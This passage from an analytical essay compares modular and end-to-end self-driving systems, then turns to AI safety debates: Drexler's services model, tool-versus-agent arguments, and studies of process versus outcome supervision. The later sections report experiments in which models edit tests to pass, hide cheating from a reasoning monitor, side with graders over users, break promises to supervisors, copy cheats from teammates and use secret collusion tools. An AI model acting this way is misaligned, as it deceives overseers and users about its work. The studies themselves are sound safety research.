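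Most planners trained to imitate people still score below PDM-Closed on the 1,118 scenarios, so the change came from closed-loop training, where a planner has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Merging the components was not the cause, because DriveRL receives the same kind of readable list of road users as PDM-Closed.

### A small network ahead of a large one

Systems that drive from camera images need a different kind of simulator. AlpaSim reconstructs real streets from recordings and renders new images as the simulated car leaves the recorded path. In the challenge that uses it, each system must fit in 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the target speed is ten plans a second.

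In November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* released a camera-only network with 68 million weights that scored higher in AlpaSim than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1, which has about 10 billion weights, on 80,000 hours of selected driving. KE:SAI trained its network on about 1,800 hours of public recordings in less than a day, using one machine with eight processors.

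KE:SAI attributes the result largely to the order of training. A network that sees its own speed from the start can learn to keep that speed, since cars in ordinary traffic mostly do, and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. A network that receives points along the route can learn to steer at them even when one lies off the road. KE:SAI therefore trained in three stages:

- The network first learned to label the road and draw boxes around objects.
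- It then learned to plan with access to its speed.
- Finally it received route points, but in only a quarter of the training examples.

The comparison between KE:SAI's network and Alpamayo adds to the evidence that labelled intermediate tasks help during training. It doesn't favour pipelines, because both systems are end-to-end. KE:SAI's training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, which may have given its network an advantage in that simulator.

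Later in the month, *Argus* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) went further by training vision and driving separately. The network first learned to drive in a simulator that draws roads, cars and traffic lights as flat coloured shapes. The researchers then froze the driving part and trained a new image encoder to give it the same internal values for a realistic image as for a flat drawing of the same scene. After training on 25 hours of these images, the larger version scored 87.3 out of 100 in AlpaSim, ahead of every imitation-trained planner in the comparison. The researchers could replace the encoder without retraining the driving part, a benefit usually associated with pipelines, although nobody can read the values that pass between the two.

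### One speed rule around a learned planner

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to a fair test of a hybrid. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, by training 5% of its weights on AlpaSim scenes. The network proposes a path, and a layer of ordinary code sets the speed along it:

v = min(v_set, v_curve, v_lead)

Here v_set comes mainly from the network's planned speed, v_curve is the highest comfortable speed for the bend ahead, and v_lead is the highest speed that leaves enough room behind the vehicle in front. If these are 15, 12 and 8 metres per second, the car's target speed is 8 metres per second.

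The car caused a front collision in 15 of 433 scenes with the full layer, and in 76 without the limit for the vehicle in front. The network, camera, routes and traffic stayed the same. The version without the limit also lacked two minor rules, but removing those alone had no clear effect.

The rule also explains why the adapted openpilot beat KE:SAI's entry, a network fine-tuned in the same simulator. Without any speed layer, the two systems scored about the same, at 0.785 and 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the layer raised the adapted openpilot's score to 0.908.

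But the jump from 15 to 76 exaggerates what a typical end-to-end system would lose without such a rule. Gao and colleagues never taught their network to slow down, because the rule did that. KE:SAI's network had no such rule and caused 31 front collisions, so learned braking can do much better than 76, though in these scenes it still did worse than the rule. The rule also depends on the network's own estimate of where the next vehicle is, so it isn't an independent check. If the network misses that vehicle, v_lead imposes no limit.

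The other cars in these tests followed recorded paths and could not react. Gao and colleagues mention a car that stops correctly, sets off later than the human driver did and is hit from behind by a recorded car that cannot brake. *AETHER* (2026), which describes a simulator with reactive traffic, finds that replay tests systematically count collisions as the planner's fault when it did not cause them. Scoring software can also be wrong. In October 2026 the organisers of NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) corrected an error that had wrongly marked some cars as leaving their route, and rescored every entry.

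### Waymo's 82%

Waymo has the strongest safety record of any driverless fleet. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), the company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, described the method in a 2025 paper covering the first 56.7 million miles. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the regulator NHTSA, and human crashes from police records in the same cities. They counted crashes regardless of fault, left out freeways, and weighted the human rate towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raised the human rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

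That last adjustment favours Waymo, but the result doesn't depend on it. If the 2026 analysis used the same figure, then without it the human rate would be 0.68 times as high and the reduction would be

1 − 0.18 / 0.68 ≈ 74%

The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. At an illustrative human rate of three injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 810 injury crashes over this distance, and Waymo would have had about 146.

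Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who studied the Cruise crash, has argued that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it is easier than matching a careful driver in a new car. He has also warned against drawing conclusions about deaths from too few miles. At the rate RAND used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a large difference in fatality rates would be hard to detect. Outsiders also depend on Waymo for the mileage figures.

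A 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the point about old cars. It compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those for recent models driven by people, and still found about 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. Waymo co-authored this study too, but insurers have their own reasons to count claims correctly.

The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers is therefore good, but it compares a complete service with people and doesn't show how the same cars would do with a single network. Waymo also credits its sensors and maps, as well as its architecture. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that the cars detected their surroundings far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed, and that better AI cannot fully make up for missing sensors or detailed maps.

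### Tesla's two sets of figures

On a safety page it launched in November 2025, Tesla reported about 5 million miles per major collision with Full Self-Driving in use, compared with about 700,000 for the average US driver. A major collision is roughly one that sets off an airbag. The Full Self-Driving figure is for supervised use, in which a driver watches the road and takes over when necessary.

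This figure measures the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes an error that would cause a major collision every 10,000 miles, and drivers catch 99.8% of these errors. The cars would then have one major collision per 5 million miles, even though the software alone would have them about 70 times as often as the average driver. Far better software with less attentive drivers could produce the same figure. Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and drivers choose when to switch the system on.

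The robotaxis had less human help, but they have driven far fewer miles. Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars, counted 14 crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA on its Austin service by mid-January 2026, and estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles. That is about one crash per 57,000 miles, but with only 14 crashes, the 95% confidence interval is about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash. Most of these cars carried an employee who could intervene. The figures are almost a year old and cover the service's first months, so they may not reflect its current software.

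| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis, first months | Tesla supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Cameras |
| Human in the car | Passengers only | Usually a safety monitor | A driver, at all times |
| Roads | Streets in selected cities | Part of Austin | Wherever owners use it |
| What the figure counts | Injury crashes | All crashes reported to NHTSA | Major collisions |
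| Compared with | Human drivers in the same areas | No matched group | The average US driver |

These rates are not directly comparable. Companies have to report robotaxi crashes that cause only minor damage, so the rate of one per 57,000 miles can't be compared with a rate of injury crashes. Even in Austin, where both companies offer rides, their sensors, service areas and supervision differ. Nebot and Berrio Perez judge that both performed well there, but their assessment is qualitative.

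The US regulator NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's supervised system since October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, and moved the case to a more advanced stage in March 2026. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023. Tesla had not yet released its end-to-end version to customers, so the car was almost certainly running the older software with hand-written planning. Poor visibility is also a problem for any design that relies on cameras alone.

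A second case, from October 2025, bears more directly on the end-to-end network, which Tesla was by then using on all roads. NHTSA cited 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws, including by running red lights and entering oncoming lanes, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A separate rule could forbid running a visible red light, provided the car recognises the light. But the reports don't include how often the cars obeyed the law, and there are no comparable figures for a modular system with the same cameras.

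### Wayve and the Chinese fleets

There is even less comparable data for other end-to-end fleets. Wayve reported driving in 90 cities in 90 days in 2025, with safety drivers on board. That shows how easily its network adapts to new places, but judging its safety would require a crash rate from driving without safety drivers.

In China, drivers must supervise most driver-assistance systems. In the best-known accident, in March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier at motorway roadworks seconds after its assistance system warned the driver, and three people died. The car was the basic version, which lacks the lidar fitted to more expensive ones, so a difference in sensors again prevents any conclusion about architecture.

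In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi came closer to equal exposure by staging a test in which 36 models faced the same hazards, including roadworks at night. Two Teslas passed five of the six motorway scenarios, more than any Chinese car, although they used only cameras and several rivals had lidar. This is a reason not to assume that more sensors always give better performance. But many of the rivals also advertised end-to-end systems, so the result does not show whether modular or end-to-end designs are safer. Each car also made only a few runs, so luck could easily have decided the results.

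### Where Waymo's hybrid failed

Waymo's recent failures show what its readable outputs and separate checking layer can miss.

In November 2026, according to Fortune, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The checking layer did not keep the cars out, possibly because it mainly checks for collisions and for breaches of traffic law that it can recognise, and a closed road can be physically clear. A list of objects may correctly include cones and two police cars but not the fact that nobody may pass.

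Waymo's engineers can use the readable outputs to tell whether a car missed a cone or misunderstood a closure, but outsiders cannot, just as they could not rerun Cruise's crash. The 82% figure counts injuries, so it would not have included these incidents even if they had happened earlier.

On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026. Its cars kept running on city streets. This is an example of controllability that needs very little modularity, because a company with a single-network car could also remove freeways from the routes the car may receive. A ban on a whole type of road also shows that Waymo had no narrower fix it trusted at the time, such as a reliable rule against entering closures.

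In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because they could pass a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. Few traffic laws are easier to write down than the one against this. Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the Austin school district reported further violations after the update.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report on a January 2026 case, the car asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Because the car had asked a question in plain English, the fault was easy to find afterwards. But a rule that says "stop if the signals are active" gives the wrong result when the answer it receives is wrong, whether that answer comes from a camera or a person.

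Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet. Engineers may know exactly which component is at fault and still need months to repair it, so the missing fix does not show that the system's structure failed to help them find the fault. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of safety, because it depends partly on how closely regulators watch a fleet and how readily a company reports problems.

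### How much to credit to architecture

Public evidence does not show how much of the gap between Waymo's and Tesla's crash records is due to architecture. The companies also differ in sensors, maps, service areas and supervision, and most of these differences favour Waymo. Architecture could account for a large share of the gap or close to none of it.

The best controlled evidence comes from AlpaSim, where one explicit limit on speed prevented 61 front collisions in 433 scenes. This result supports adding simple checks to a network that brakes poorly, but it doesn't show how much such a check would help a network that Tesla or Wayve has trained on millions of hours of driving.

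A company with a large fleet could find out which of two designs is safer by running them on identical cars and assigning the cars to trips at random. Suppose one design has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles and the other has half as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 49 crashes with one design and 25 with the other, or roughly 100 million miles with each. Waymo had driven more than that in total by June 2026. But given its view of pure end-to-end systems, Waymo is unlikely to run one without a safety driver, and with a safety driver the results would again depend on the human as well as the design.

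## Advanced AI as many services or one agent

AI safety researchers disagree in a similar way about future systems that would outperform people at most intellectual work. Much of the early writing, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described such a system as a single agent that pursues a goal in the world, improves its own abilities and becomes too powerful for anyone to correct. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that developers can get the same abilities from many separate services, an arrangement Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. His proposal extends the case for modular pipelines to AI as a whole.

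### Drexler's argument

The argument starts from the premise that bounded services can together do anything a general agent could. A bounded service has a limited task, such as translating a page or checking a bridge design, and a limited time to do it. Drexler points to AI research itself, which people already divide into tasks such as designing chips, searching for better network architectures and building benchmarks. None of these tasks requires a system that can do all the others. If AI automates them one by one, progress speeds up without any system rewriting itself. One service would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover whatever people want done. The results could include useful agents, but in a talk at EA Global (2018) Drexler said that agents "are not central" and called them "products."

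Drexler next argues that bounded services need no long-term goals. Bostrom had argued that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler replies that this applies only to goals that concern the indefinite future. A translation system has no goal beyond the text it is translating, even if it learns a lot of chemistry or history in order to translate better. Drexler adds that training for efficiency would remove computation that doesn't serve the task, leaving optimized components no spare computation for planning world domination. This holds only if training penalizes extra computation. A developer who lets a model reason for hours about one problem leaves plenty of room for computation unrelated to it.

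From these premises he concludes that people can keep directing the whole system. They can ask several services for competing proposals, have other services criticize the proposals, and then choose one. He accepts that markets and battlefields may force people to hand over fast, tactical decisions. But he sees little incentive to give up control of strategic decisions, because quality matters more than speed in those decisions and people can evaluate the advice they get.

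### Would agents win anyway?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only inform people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act on their own. One reason is that waiting for human approval slows a system down. If a task takes 1,000 actions and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checking alone takes more than eight hours. Branwen also argues that agents learn better, because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. For example, choosing which experiment to run next is an action that a system can learn to do well.

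Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy partly addresses this problem. If only ten of the 1,000 actions are strategic and each needs ten minutes, the person spends 100 minutes. But someone has to identify those ten beforehand, and many small choices can add up to a strategy that nobody approved.

Another objection is that an AI built only to give advice may advise its owner to let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking an AI for the best plan for achieving a goal with its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. Drexler replies that developers can train a system to describe options with their costs and risks without training it to get any of them accepted. The owner could then see "put the AI in charge" on the list and reject it. He concedes that competition may still favour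 systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can choose to build tools rather than agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies want agents because their customers do.

Drexler writes that people will probably build agents unless somebody prevents it, and that agents with open-ended aims, such as making as much money as possible, present "particularly difficult problems". *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, an online comment, quotes a later post in which Drexler called the importance of agent-focused concerns "assumed, not debated". He claims that powerful services can come first and help people control the agents. That order has been roughly right so far, since language models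 could translate and summarize before they could work on their own for long. But the services have not removed the demand for agents, so Branwen has the better case on incentives.

### Would the services stay separate?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo doubts many of the conclusions of Drexler's model and questions whether services would stay separate. A company that offers email and calendar services has a reason to merge them, because each works better with the other's data.

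Drexler expected AI systems to be trained separately for different tasks. He asked why training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would offer a compelling advantage, and found it implausible that reinforcement learning in a single system would produce both witty conversation and skilful driving. Later work showed that a network can learn to converse, translate and write code from a single training task, text prediction, much as Sutton's Bitter Lesson would suggest. Waymo's research model EMMA extends this approach to planning a car's path.

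This is a serious failure of the forecast but weakens the safety argument less. Drexler defines services by what they do, not by how developers build them, so a company can run one model as a hundred services. The services are then separated by limits on each call, which receives only the documents for its own task, may take only a few actions, and leaves no memory for later calls. However, all hundred services share any faults the model has.

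### When the parts add up to an agent

Even if no service has a long-term goal, the system they form might pursue one. Drexler calls the case for treating such a system as a single agent "extraordinarily weak". An agent in the relevant sense maximizes a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a group need not have one. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C, and rank them as follows:

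- Service 1: A, then B, then C
- Service 2: B, then C, then A
- Service 3: C, then A, then B

The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. A utility function U would need U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A), which is impossible.

The example shows that a group of services need not act as one agent, but a designer can easily build a group that does. Suppose an ordinary program stores the goal "increase revenue". Every minute it calls one service to choose the next step, another to carry it out, and a third to measure the result. Each call ends within a minute and leaves no memory in the service, yet the whole system pursues the goal for months. Keeping state outside the language model made the customer-service system PolicyGuide more reliable, but it can also make a group of short-lived services persistent.

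Drexler accepts much of this. He writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and that more study is needed on how to avoid unintended agent-like behaviour. As with Leveson's objection about accidents, someone therefore has to analyse the whole system as well as its parts. Drexler still expects bounded components to make the problem easier to solve, and he is probably right in the revenue example, because an inspector can read the stored goal and delete it.

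### Supervising steps instead of outcomes

In a related proposal about training, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought recommended in 2022 supervising an AI system's process instead of its outcomes. They described designs ranging from one where people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each step, to one where developers train the whole system on its final results.

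If a system takes steps s₁, …, s_T and produces a result y, outcome training gives the whole sequence one score, R(y). Process training gives each step its own score,

q(s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1})

which a reviewer assigns without waiting to see how things turn out. Suppose a coding model finds that one of the tests for its program expects a wrong answer. It adds a line that returns this wrong answer whenever the test runs. The program passes, so outcome training rewards the line. A reviewer who reads that step can reject it.

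Process supervision can also cover tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as long-range forecasts. But it takes more work, and the reviewer may reject a good step because it is unfamiliar or approve a bad one that looks reasonable. If the steps are written reasoning, they may also leave out what determined the action. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalized models when a monitor found cheating in their reasoning. Under strong optimization, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

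Developers have moved far towards training models on outcomes. They let a model work through a whole coding task, run automatic tests on the result, and reinforce whatever passed. People can still approve or block an agent's individual actions when it is in use, as several systems described earlier allow. This limits what the agent does but doesn't change what training rewarded.

### Siding with the grader

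Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that outcome training would produce systems that game the measure of success. A model that does good work and one that optimizes for its grader's approval behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) by changing what a model believed about the grader.

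They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos, according to which the grader rewards a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If R is how often a copy's code has the feature, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership does not) − R(leadership wants f, grader does not)

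A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over users'. The conflict between the two preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too, and follow the preference to please them.

The researchers applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, all before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when two of the others conflicted with each other, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to authority.

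Højmark and colleagues then studied honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before it read any documents. Coming to believe that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed its behavior little, but coming to believe that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. A safety test that visibly grades honesty could make such a model look far more honest than it is elsewhere.

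Højmark and colleagues hypothesize that outcome training was the cause, but they had no model trained on steps for comparison. They followed a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of their four main tests. A model trained on steps might also learn to aim for high scores from the person or program that grades each step.

A second experiment tested the cause more directly by comparing two models before and after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. The training rewarded only accepted solutions and did not supervise the steps. Both models learned to pass by editing the test files. On one choice of code style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This supports the worry about outcome training when the grader is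 easy to cheat, but training with a stricter grader might have had a smaller effect.

These results also weaken Drexler's second premise. He stresses that rewards are signals for the training algorithm, and that the trained system need not value them. But the o3 results suggest that a trained model can act on beliefs about how its work is scored. A bounded service, such as a code reviewer, could learn this as easily as a general agent, so dividing the work among services does not remove the problem.

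### One cheat in a team of agents

If one service learns to cheat, keeping the services separate might at least contain the damage. Vaid tested this with teams of AI agents, mostly running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

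When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, where code that had passed the tests was marked "accepted". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated with no outside cheater involved. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The fairest test of the record itself is therefore an experiment that planted the cheats, in which adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

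Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them a method that worked.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the networks, because only the agents next to the planted cheater were assigned a cheating neighbour at random. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

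### Why these agents are weak modules

Drexler argued that people can readily prevent AI systems from colluding, and listed conditions that make collusion harder. Vaid's networks met few of them.

| Condition that hinders collusion | Vaid's networks |
|---|---|
| Many participants | Met, with 256 agents |
| A single defector spoils the plan | Not met, because each agent could cheat alone |
| Participants with different histories and aims | Not met, because all ran on the same model |
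| One decision each, mostly hidden from the others | Not met, because agents worked for several rounds and saw their neighbours' code |

The experiments therefore show what can happen in teams without the separation he recommends, but they do not refute him. The agents also did not collude in the usual sense, since copying a neighbour requires no agreement. Language models can also collude deliberately. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), agents in two simulated games used secret collusion tools when doing so gave them an advantage, even when the tools were described as unfair and harmful to others.

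Agents that share a model also share a cause of failure, like two sensors in the same fog. If three reviewers are copies that miss exactly the same cheats, the second and third catch nothing that the first missed. Using different models may help. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid did not test whether such agents stop cheating from spreading in a mixed team, and cites work by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

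The other weakness is the interface, because agents that exchange code and ordinary language can pass on anything one of them has worked out, including a way to cheat. A car's detector can send its planner a false position, but it cannot teach the planner new behaviour through a list of positions. Agents can also pass on good behaviour. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Align Once* that a single cooperative agent could spread cooperation to untrained agents through conversation alone. In one of Vaid's experiments with unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning from an honest teammate, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, when 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

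Vaid also tested something closer to a real boundary between agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen an accepted cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. The agents all used the same model, so the narrower interface removed most of the effect without retraining. However, agents that share only notes can't use their teammates' working code, which is often the reason for sharing a record. Vaid suggests keeping the record but marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.
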